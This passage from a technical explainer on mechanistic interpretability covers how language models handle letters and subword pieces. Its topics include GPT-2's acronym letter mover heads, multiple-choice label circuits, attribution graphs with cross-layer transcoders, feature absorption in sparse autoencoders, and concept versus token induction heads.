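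The experiments don't show how having "K" as the last letter makes a head attend to " L". The mechanism could be like that of an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The early heads may leave a record at " L" that the previous initial was "K". A letter mover head at the position of "K" could then match its query to that record. Changing either the earlier words or the written letters would break the match, which is consistent with the experimental results. Path patching into the queries and keys of head 8.11 would test this directly.

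### Reading position from the start token

For the first letter, the model has no earlier letter to match, so it must identify the first word in some other way. GPT-2's learned position vectors seem to contribute little to this, because the attention of the letter mover heads barely changed when García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped these vectors between the first and third initials.

They then tested an idea from earlier work on a four-layer transformer. The model reads a special start token before the text, and every later position can attend to it. Because of the causal mask, early positions can attend to fewer tokens, so the start token tends to receive more of their attention. If a head spread its attention evenly, the start token would receive a third of the attention from " C", which is third in the sequence, a fifth from " K" and a seventh from " L". The head's output at each initial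 would then depend on how early that initial appears, and later heads could use that output to infer position.

To test this, the researchers took one head at a time and swapped the first initial's attention to the start token with the third initial's. For several heads, this lowered the logit difference. The researchers then made the swap in all the heads where it had lowered the logit difference by at least 1%, and examined which tokens head 8.11 attended to. Its attention shifted noticeably, most of all when the model was predicting the first letter. When they also swapped the position vectors, the average prediction for the first letter changed from the first word's initial to the third's.

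That last result is stronger evidence than the drop in the logit difference, because any damage can lower a score but wouldn't usually redirect the model to one particular word. The account is still incomplete, because swapping the first and second initials, or the second and third, had almost no effect. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that these pairs are too close together for the swap to change much. With evenly spread attention, though, swapping the first two would change the numbers by 0.13, compared with 0.19 for the first and third. That should have produced a visible effect, unless real heads distribute their attention very differently.

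### Are eight heads enough?

García-Carrasco and colleagues next replaced every head's output with its average over the 800 prompts, then restored the eight heads step by step. With no heads restored, the logit difference was negative. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised it from about −1 to about 2 for the third letter. With all eight restored, performance slightly exceeded that of the full model, perhaps because some of the other heads normally lower the correct letter's score.

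The paper is unclear about whether the MLPs were averaged too. It describes ablating "every other component" outside the circuit, but it mentions only heads when it describes the test's starting point and states the conclusion. Separately, the researchers had patched the MLPs and found them irrelevant. They had expected this, because an MLP can't move information between positions.

A later experiment suggests that the MLPs do matter. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2025) presents an algorithm for cutting GPT-2 Small down to the parts it needs to predict the third letter of an acronym. The algorithm works backwards from the last layer, replacing each component with its average output and keeping the replacement if the model's predictions barely change.

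| What the algorithm could remove | Reduction in parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads only | 32.9% | 99.9% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 63.7% | 78.6% |

One pruned model kept only two heads and all 12 MLPs, and it got every test acronym right. Another kept three heads but only six MLPs and scored 83.6%. Since the second model had more heads, the missing MLPs are the most likely cause of its errors. The earlier patching may have missed the MLPs' contribution because it tested them one at a time. If several MLPs perform the same function, the others can compensate when one is patched.

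The pruned models also kept few of the original eight heads, averaging between one and two when the algorithm could remove only heads and about three when it could also remove MLPs. García-Carrasco and colleagues say this is because some of the eight contribute very little and others can be replaced by their average output without much harm. The two studies also used different measures. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct letter ranks first, so a head that just widens that letter's lead can be removed without lowering accuracy. The eight heads are therefore better understood as those that influence the answer than as the smallest set that can produce it.

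### Heads with more than one job

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists the heads that earlier researchers found for several tasks in GPT-2 Small. Five of the eight acronym heads also appear in the lists for other tasks, although the name "letter mover" suggests that these heads specialise in letters.

| Head | Role in acronyms | Role in another task |
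|---|---|---|
| 8.11 | Letter mover | Copies the "32" in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" |
| 9.9 | Letter mover | Copies the name in indirect object identification |
| 2.2 and 4.11 | Link each initial to the one before | Previous-token heads in indirect object identification |
| 5.8 | Carries information about the words to the acronym | Induction head in indirect object identification |

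In the task with years, the model must complete the second date with a number above 32. The head that copies an initial therefore also copies a two-digit number. It is probably a general copying head that copies whatever other components direct its attention to. Head 5.8's role as an induction head also fits the matching mechanism suggested above, but doesn't prove that the model uses this mechanism for acronyms.

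Haklay and colleagues also tested whether the published division into three groups reflects real differences between the heads. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They exchanged the QK circuits and OV circuits of each pair separately and defined the distance between the heads as

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{QK}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

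where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the probabilities for the next token changed. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with positive scores for groups whose members are closer to one another than to other heads.

The published grouping scored 0.16, while random groupings averaged −0.18. The published groups therefore capture some real structure, but the boundaries between them aren't sharp, as expected given that heads 8.11 and 10.10 have two roles. An AI system that Haklay and colleagues built to analyse circuits produced a grouping that scored 0.30, but this was its best result over many runs and its average was close to zero, so it isn't strong evidence for a better division.

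### Copying a letter is not extracting one

The main limit of the acronym study is its choice of words. The tokenizer had already separated each initial from the rest of its word, so the letter mover heads could copy the L in "Lender" directly instead of deriving it from a whole-word token. Fewer than 6% of the nouns on the original list split this way. Common words such as "Chief" are usually single tokens, so they have no separate initial to copy.

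García-Carrasco and colleagues also found the same circuit with synthetic words, each made of a capital letter followed by one to three random lowercase tokens. This shows that the result doesn't depend on nouns or on two-token words, and suggests that the heads don't rely on the model's knowledge of the word.

The same heads might still extract an initial from a whole word. An OV circuit is a linear map, and linear probes can read a token's first letter from GPT-J's embeddings. If GPT-2's embeddings are similar, an OV circuit could in principle turn " Chief" into "C". Researchers could check this by passing whole-word embeddings through the letter mover heads' weights and measuring which letters the heads promote. Researchers have since used attribution graphs to trace how a model forms an acronym from words that are each a single token.

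### Letters as answer labels

Models also have to find and output a letter when they answer multiple-choice questions. The letter labels an option and usually has nothing to do with the option's spelling, but the task is similar. The model has to identify the relevant item, find its letter and output that letter at the end of the prompt.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads per layer. The researchers used questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional exams, with four options labelled (A) to (D). Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 26%, about the same as guessing. It did somewhat better when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, so the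 smaller model could identify some of the right answers but couldn't connect them to their labels.

The causal mask makes that connection harder. Each label comes before its option, so the vector at "C" can't contain any information about the text of option C. Chinchilla solves this with two groups of heads:

1. Content gatherer heads look from the end of the prompt to the last tokens of the correct option. The most influential is head 18 in layer 24.
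2. Correct letter heads look from the end of the prompt to the correct label and raise the score of that letter. The most influential is head 62 in layer 40.

Path patching showed that the content gatherers affect the answer mainly by changing the queries of the correct letter heads. The content gatherers supply information about which option is right, and the correct letter heads use it to find the label. In GPT-2's acronyms, the last letter written similarly helps guide the letter mover heads.

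Lieberum and colleagues then examined what this information looks like. They split each query $q$ and key $k$ into its average over many prompts ($\mu$) and the part specific to one prompt ($\delta$), so that the attention score becomes

$$q \cdot k = (q_\mu + q_\delta) \cdot (k_\mu + k_\delta)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and only the product of the two prompt-specific parts distinguished the correct label from the others. The researchers could compress the prompt-specific parts to three dimensions without reducing performance. In those dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D form the corners of a tetrahedron, the simplest arrangement of four equally spaced points.

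These dimensions could encode either the letters themselves or their places in the list. To find out, the researchers replaced A to D with random capitals. The compressed heads kept only a third to a half of their effect, so the dimensions seem to encode both "second item in the list" and something specific to "B". With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

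A correct letter head can copy a letter only if the vector at the label identifies that letter in a form the head can read. In Chinchilla, many MLPs build up this information at the label positions, mostly after layer 15, whichever answer is correct. If MLPs in GPT-2 Small do something similar at the initials, that would explain both the faint diagonal for head 8.11 and the errors of the model that lost half its MLPs. Nobody appears to have tested this.

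The full Chinchilla circuit is more complicated than these two groups. Lieberum and colleagues found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) that account for 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct letter. Some heads attend to the same label whatever the answer, and others spread their attention over all four. When B was the correct answer, patching almost any of these components individually lowered B's score, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

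In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) later found a similar division in smaller open models, using versions of Olmo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They moved the correct option to a different place in the list and patched the final position. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, the answer changed at layer 24 because of a single attention head. A few heads in later layers then raised the score of the chosen letter. The MLPs raised the scores of all four labels about equally, so they helped the model answer with a label but not choose which one.

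Wiegreffe and colleagues also kept the correct option in the same position and changed only the labels, from letters to numbers. Patching then took effect at layer 29 instead of layer 24. They suggest that layer 24 determines which position in the list is correct, and layer 29 produces the symbol for that position.

This order became visible when the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X. Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, even though all the labels in the prompt, including those in the worked examples, were the unusual ones. Olmo switched abruptly to the right set of letters at layer 29, and Qwen did so at layer 23 of 28. A head can't copy the label "B" from a list that doesn't contain it, so before the switch these models seem to turn a place in the list into the letter that usually goes with it, and then later replace that letter with the one in the prompt.

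## Tracing an acronym through interpretable features

The letter mover heads in GPT-2 Small copied initials that the tokenizer had already separated from their words. If a word is a single token, the model first has to extract the initial from the word's vector, and knowing which heads matter doesn't explain how it does this. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) followed individual features through a model instead of whole heads. One of their examples is an acronym built from single-token words.

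### Features in place of MLPs

A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit for an explanation. Researchers usually attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs using many more features than the MLPs have neurons. A penalty during training keeps most features inactive on any one token. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes.

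Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Because one feature can write to many layers, the chains of features from input to output are shorter than when each layer has its own transcoder. In one graph, they averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7.

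The acronym example uses an 18-layer research model. Its largest transcoder has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active at each token. When these features replaced all the MLPs, the model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add fixed corrections for whatever the transcoder missed. These corrections guarantee that the output exactly matches the original's, so the match isn't evidence that both models reach the answer in the same way.

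### Drawing and pruning the graph

Ameisen and colleagues also fix every head's attention pattern, along with the normalisation, at the values from the original run. Heads still carry information between positions, but where they look no longer depends on anything. Every influence between two features is then linear:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes to the target feature through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. The influences arriving at a feature add up to its total input before the threshold.

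An attribution graph draws these influences as arrows between token embeddings, active features, the fixed corrections (called error nodes) and possible output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. The researchers ignore the arrows' signs and rescale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over routes of any length, is

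$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

They rank the nodes by influence on the output and, by default, keep those that account for about 80% of that influence. The table shows how this setting affects the graph for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model continues with "SG". Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

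| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### Three letters in one token

The main example is a made-up organisation:

"The National Digital Analytics Group (N"

The model continues with "DAG". Its tokenizer marks capitals with a separate Caps Lock token, so the output is the single token "dag". GPT-2 Small wrote its acronyms one letter at a time, but this model has to combine three initials in the right order at one position.

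To make the graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues group features that play the same role on this prompt into supernodes. Three features are active on "Digital", for example, and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. Those differences don't matter here, because the acronym depends only on the word's first letter.

Three main routes lead to the answer, "DAG". Features for "Digital" promote a group labelled "say D_", which favours tokens that begin with D. Features for "Analytics" promote "say _A", which favours tokens whose second letter is A, and features for "Group" promote features that favour tokens ending in G. A group labelled "say DA_" depends on both "Digital" and "Analytics", and a "say DAG" feature promotes the complete token. Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym has started with N. The word "National" has almost no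 influence in the graph.

The researchers then tested these routes by setting a group's features to the negative of their normal values in a range of layers and measuring the effect on later layers. Suppressing the group for each word made the group for its initial less active. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also reduced "say DA_", but suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" at this strength had only a minor effect on the score of "dag". Suppressing "say _A", which contains one feature compared with six in "say D_", did have an effect when it was five times as strong.

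Some of these results were almost certain in advance. With attention fixed, a direct arrow represents a fixed linear effect, so suppressing "Digital" is nearly bound to weaken "say D_". Ameisen and colleagues point this out and say the real test is whether the effects continue to later features and the output. For each group, they also chose the range of layers that lowered the answer's score most. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the order of the steps than for the relative strength of the routes.

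In a broader check on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in each graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence assigned in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. In a separate test, the replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after a disturbance, but the difference grew substantially over further layers.

### Getting a letter out of a whole word

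The arrow from "Digital" to "say D_" runs from the word's position to the position of "N", so attention heads must carry the information. Ameisen and colleagues interpret this to mean that the heads' OV circuits write the initial in a form that MLPs at the destination then amplify. The graph also has direct arrows from each word's features to "dag", which pass through heads but no later MLP, so the heads' output already favours the right token to some degree.

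The spelling experiments left open whether attention heads carry a word's identity or its letters to the position where the model writes the letters. These direct arrows suggest that, for acronyms, at least some of the information the heads carry is about letters. Getting a letter from a whole-word token is also the main advance over the GPT-2 circuit.

However, the graph doesn't show where the letter first appears. A cross-layer feature that detects "Digital" in an early layer can also write to the outputs of later MLPs at the same position. If one of those MLPs computes that the word begins with D, the graph may show that computation as part of the "Digital" feature. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar loss of detail on another prompt, where separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features and the cross-layer transcoder reduced it to features in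 layer 1.

It is also unclear how the model puts the letters in order. Attention heads move information from all three words to the same position, and what a head writes there depends only on the source it attends to. Either the vectors at the three words already contain their order, or different heads supply the first, second and third letters. Each arrow in the graph combines all the heads, so the graph can't show which is the case.

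The groups "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" are in layer 13 and beyond, about 70% of the way through the model. Letter mover heads in GPT-2 Small begin at a similar relative depth, though this compares features with heads.

### What fixed attention hides

The heads must attend to "Digital" to produce a D, but the graph doesn't explain why they do. The "N" already written may help direct their attention, as the written letters did in GPT-2 Small. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly because it influences attention, which would explain why it barely appears in the graph. Their interventions couldn't test this because they also kept the attention patterns fixed.

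In some tasks, this omission leaves out the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with options A, B and C. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features at the letter B in the question, but it didn't show how the model chose B over A and C.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this step. If the vectors at the two positions a head compares are sums of features, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

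$$\text{score} = \Big(\sum_m a_m v_m + \epsilon_q\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_n a_n v_n + \epsilon_k\Big)$$

Here $v_m$ and $v_n$ are the directions of the features at the two positions, $a_m$ and $a_n$ are their activations, and each $\epsilon$ is the part that no feature covers. The largest terms indicate which pairs of features made the head attend. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow. With transcoders, the number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they switched to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which reconstruct the residual stream itself from features. They trained one SAE for every layer so that each arrow spans a single layer.

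In the question about the war, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features at option B. When the researchers suppressed those features there and added them at another option, the model's answer changed to that option.

Another case from Kamath and colleagues is closer to acronyms. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Earlier heads record at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". Later heads then attend to "Sally", partly because of features there that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing those features from the attention calculation in 3 to 10% of heads made the model predict generic aunts' names instead. Similar matching could guide the heads in an acronym, but none of their cases is an acronym.

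The method explains a head's score for one position, but how much the head attends to that position also depends on the scores of the others. A head may attend to "Digital" partly because something lowers the score of "National", and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand.

An explanation from one prompt may also fail to describe what a head does in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examines an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. The same head attends from "ability" back to "interpret" when the tokenizer splits "interpretability", and from "776" back to "1" in "1776". On single examples, the matching features suggested that the head would attend back to the "1" in every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried the years one by one, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

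Error nodes leave a different kind of gap, since the graph doesn't show where they come from. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a harmful request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal back to those words. This is a serious drawback for spelling research, where experiments often focus on unusual strings of letters.

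### An open library and automatic labels

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open library that draws these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. It also runs on the website Neuronpedia, where users can trace a prompt and intervene on features without writing code. The library fixes attention in the same way, so it has the same limit.

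A demonstration repeated a known result about a prompt whose answer is the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Gemma 2 2B, the graph contained a group of "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". Suppressing that group and adding features for California changed the top answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

Annotating a graph by hand can take a researcher one or two hours, and the choice of groups is partly subjective. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step for graphs made of MLP neurons. It calculates how much each input token contributes to each neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. It groups neurons that match on both, and language models then write a description of each group. Another model uses each description to predict the group's values, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted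 and actual values.

On the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's. The automatic descriptions of the groups' effects on the output scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert's. Three of the groups promote a particular kind of answer, much like "say D_". For all three, the automatic description of the output scored at least as high as the expert's, but the automatic description of the input scored lower. For "say Austin", the input description scored 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the expert's.

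Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method: they gave a language model the feature descriptions and asked it to sort them into groups. In 100 questions like the one about Dallas, this method found the intermediate state or country 97 times, at about five cents per graph. But it ignores each feature's layer, position and connections, and its labels were too coarse to capture how the model being studied does arithmetic. The labels could also be too coarse for an acronym graph, because "say D_" and "say _A" are useful only if the labels show where each letter goes in the acronym.

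### When a first-letter feature stays silent

A feature with a sensible label can also fail on some of the words it should cover. *A is for Absorption* shows this for first letters. The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter on Gemma 2 2B's vectors, then looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe. In layer 3, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It activated on most tokens beginning with S but not on " short", even though the probe classified that token correctly and the model could name its first letter.

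A different feature, which responds to "short" in its various forms, was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Ablating it affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The "short" feature was representing the first letter in place of the general feature, which the researchers call feature absorption.

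Absorption results from SAE training, which rewards using few active features. The word "short" always starts with S, so an accurate description would need both the "short" feature and the general "starts with S" feature. The SAE can instead build the S direction into the "short" feature and leave the general one inactive, which gives the same reconstruction with one active feature. The researchers confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only in the presence of another, the SAE merged their directions, and the more general feature no longer activated when the specific one was present.

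The first-letter tests used SAEs, but transcoders have a similar penalty on active features, and Ameisen and colleagues list absorption among their method's problems. It could mislead someone reading an acronym graph in at least two ways:

1. If one of the words is "Short", the graph may contain no "starts with S" feature. A reader could conclude that the model handles this word by a different route, or that it doesn't represent the first letter at all. Suppressing the general feature would seem to confirm this, because it is already inactive.
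2. In the real example, arrows run from "Digital" straight to "say D_". This looks as though the heads extract the letter on the way. But the "Digital" features may have absorbed a "starts with D" direction, in which case the letter was already available at the word and the heads only had to move it.

The second possibility is plausible, since probes can read first letters from token embeddings before any layer runs. Researchers could test it by removing the "starts with D" direction from the output of the "Digital" features and checking whether the "say D_" feature still activates.

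The opposite problem, feature splitting, occurs when several narrow features take the place of a general one. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, separate features responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". Ameisen and colleagues looked for a general "say 'during'" feature in Haiku using twelve prompts that the model completes with that word, but no feature was active on all twelve. Grouping features by hand can repair splitting within one graph. It doesn't reliably repair absorption, because a reader can't tell from the label "short" that the feature also encodes the letter S.

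More recent measurements show that absorption is still common. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeated the first-letter test on GPT-2 Small. They counted how often all of a letter's main features were inactive, or nearly so, while another feature supplied much of the letter's direction. This happened 21.4% of the time in the best of the standard SAEs they trained, and 8.7% of the time in their own design, which lets a feature occupy several dimensions. On Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 17.0% with an existing SAE to 4.4% with theirs, though that comparison is less controlled because they hadn't trained both under the same conditions.

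The new design reconstructs GPT-2's vectors slightly less well than the standard SAEs, scoring 98.7% compared with more than 99.5%. Its features are also somewhat harder to describe in words. A language model that predicted their activity from a written description scored 83.2%, compared with 86.3 to 88.4% for the standard features.

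## How word-level information selects the next piece of a word

To write a word that the tokenizer splits, a model has to produce every piece in order, not just one letter per word as in an acronym. Llama 2 7B, for example, writes "windowpane" as "window" + "p" + "ane". The best-understood case is copying a word that appeared earlier in the text.

### Copying one token at a time

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the score of B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. At first, the vectors at B and at the second A share nothing that a head could match. A head in an earlier layer therefore attends from B to the position before it and copies A's identity into B's vector. A head in a later layer can then match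 the second A with the copy of A's identity in B's vector, attend to B and copy B. A transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs is enough to do this.

Suppose a text contains "waxwing", which splits into "w" + "ax" + "wing". When "w" appears again, an induction head attends to "ax" and promotes it. Once the model has written "ax", the same head attends to "wing". The head needs no information about the word as a whole, so it can also copy a random string of tokens.

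Models seem to develop induction heads because they need to copy. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a built-in copying head and tested them on repeated random sequences. With sequences of 128 tokens, these models copied better than ordinary models and had 4 induction heads rather than 13 to 15.

### Finding heads that copy whole words

Copying token by token can't explain translation. The French for "potatoes" may split into four pieces and the English into "pot" + "atoes", and no French piece corresponds to "pot". Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, therefore looked for heads that carry a whole word at once. Their test measures a head's effect on the token after the next one:

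1. In the clean run, the model reads some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a new line with the same random tokens followed by "w".
2. In the corrupted run, other random tokens replace the whole first line, so "waxwing" no longer appears there.
3. The researchers save one head's output at the last random token before the second "w" in the clean run. They insert it at the same place in the corrupted run and measure how much the probability of "ax" rises.

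The model predicts "ax" one position later, at "w". If a head's output before "w" already makes "ax" more likely, the head has probably carried information about more than the next token. The concept copying score of a head $h$ is the average rise over 1,024 names and phrases:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P(c_2 \mid h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\Big]$$

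Here $C$ is the set of names and phrases, and $c_2$ is the second piece of each. A separate token copying score uses random tokens in place of the name and measures the effect on the next token. Feucht and colleagues call heads with high scores on the first measure "concept induction heads" and those with high scores on the second "token induction heads".

They computed both scores for every head in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The scores were uncorrelated in Llama 3 and negatively correlated in the other models, which means few heads do both jobs. Concept heads were concentrated in the early-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and often late. Some heads also promoted the second token of a random sequence, but the largest such effect was at most a third as large as for names, so concept heads don't simply copy lists of tokens.

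Single heads have tiny effects, however. The top concept head in Llama 2 7B, head 14.1, scored 0.0011, so it raised the probability of the second piece by about a tenth of a percentage point. The next head scored about ten times lower. The stronger evidence for concept heads comes from where they attend and from experiments on many heads at once.

A word's representation forms at its last piece, so a head that copies the word should attend there. When Llama 2 7B was about to repeat "windowpane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". Across all its heads, the concept copying score correlated with attention to a name's last piece (r = 0.44), and the token copying score with attention to the next token (r = 0.63). The division isn't strict, since head 11.2 ranks third for token copying but also attends to the ends of words.

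### Removing each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues next ablated the top-ranked heads of each kind, replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary text. Each prompt listed ten words, then listed their translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies, stopping just before the tenth. An answer counted as correct if its first token was right. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B.

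| Task | Without the top concept heads | Without the top token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | The model fails |
| Copying or capitalising English words | Little change | Little change |

Token heads and concept heads can both copy an English word, so the model can still copy one after either kind is removed. Concept heads can't copy random tokens, which have no meaning to carry, and token heads can't produce a translation, because it doesn't contain the tokens they would copy.

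The separation is less clear in other models. In OLMo 2 7B, ablating concept heads also harmed the copying of random tokens. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating token heads also harmed performance on translation, synonym and antonym tasks. Feucht and colleagues are not sure why, but they suggest that the two kinds of head may not have fully separated in Pythia, which trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. Some of OLMo's concept heads began as token heads earlier in training, though this pattern was less clear in Pythia.

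When the researchers ablated 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the models paraphrased instead. Llama 2 7B changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure", but kept most of the meaning. Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The name "dual route" comes from a similar pattern in human reading. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" as "parrot", which suggests the patient could access a word's meaning without its spelling.

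The paraphrases are only examples, and some were unfaithful to the original. With 32 heads ablated, much of Pythia's sentence had no basis in the original, and Llama 3 8B was the only model whose rewritten code did the same thing as the original code. Feucht and colleagues chose to ablate 32 heads because this produced paraphrasing without stopping copying entirely.

They also tested what information concept heads carry. They saved the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama 2 7B translated a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them while it translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model often wrote the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. The heads' outputs therefore determine which word the model writes, but not its language. A different group, called function vector heads, can change the language. Inserting their outputs from a French-to-English prompt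 into a German-to-Russian one made the model translate the German word into English instead of Russian, although this didn't work for every pair of languages.

Other researchers have since found similar signs of two routes. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) reports that ablating a small set of concept heads greatly reduced accuracy at reusing a person's pronoun. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) surveyed 1,024 attention heads and found behaviour consistent with separate routes, but did not ablate the heads. In that survey, induction, other kinds of copying and tracking structure such as quotation marks together accounted for only about a tenth of the attention, excluding attention to the tokens that heads attend to by default (attention sinks).

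### Which route supplies which piece

Llama 2 7B splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane", and its early layers build a representation of the whole word at "ane". When the model repeats the word, token heads at the position before the second "windowpane" copy "window" directly. Concept heads copy the whole-word representation, which later layers also turn into "window". Token heads can then match the second "window" with the first and copy "p", then do the same for "ane". The whole-word representation is still available at the first "ane" and can also help predict "p" and "ane".

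The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Piece | Token heads | Concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| First piece of an exact copy | Can supply it | Can supply it |
| First piece of a translation | Not needed in most models | Needed |
| Second piece of an exact copy | Can probably supply it, by matching the first piece | Raise its probability slightly, from the position before the word |
| Later pieces | Can probably supply them in the same way | Not tested separately |

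The ablations scored only the first token of each answer, so they provide good evidence about first pieces and almost none about later ones. The copying score measures the second piece, but the prompt already contained the first piece. In the translation experiment, the researchers reinserted the concept heads' outputs at every new token, so the results can't show whether one transfer is enough to produce a whole word.

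One of the paraphrases suggests that token heads aren't essential for later pieces. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama 2 7B still wrote "opalescent", a rare word that its tokenizer almost certainly splits. But the model may have used the remaining token heads. A direct test would ablate each kind of head only at the position of "window", after the model has written it, and check whether "p" still follows.

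### Heads that map fragments to words

A model can also produce a word that hasn't appeared in the text, so it must store some links between pieces and words in its weights. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, searched for such links without running any text. For each head, they computed

$$M = E\,W_{OV}\,U$$

where $E$ is the embedding table, $W_{OV}$ is the head's OV circuit as a single matrix and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. Each entry of $M$ scores how strongly the head promotes one token when it attends to another. They took the 30 tokens that each head affects most strongly, listed the five tokens it promotes most for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern.

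In Pythia 6.9B, head 16.1 maps "inhib" to "inhibition", "resil" to "resilience" and "toler" to "tolerance". Elhelo and Geva describe this as completing subwords, but the head promotes the whole word, while the correct continuation of "inhib" is only the rest of it, such as "ition". The head also maps "reluct" to "resistance" and "prophyl" to "protection", so it seems to link fragments to words with related meanings. It may help later positions use a word that the tokenizer has split, which is closer to detokenization than to choosing the next piece.

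Like other analyses of a head's OV weights, this one doesn't show how often head 16.1 attends to such fragments or how earlier layers change its input. The descriptions can also be wrong. Five people checked a sample of heads and found that 80% of GPT-4o's judgments about whether there was a pattern were correct. In most of the errors, GPT-4o had reported a pattern that the checkers couldn't find.

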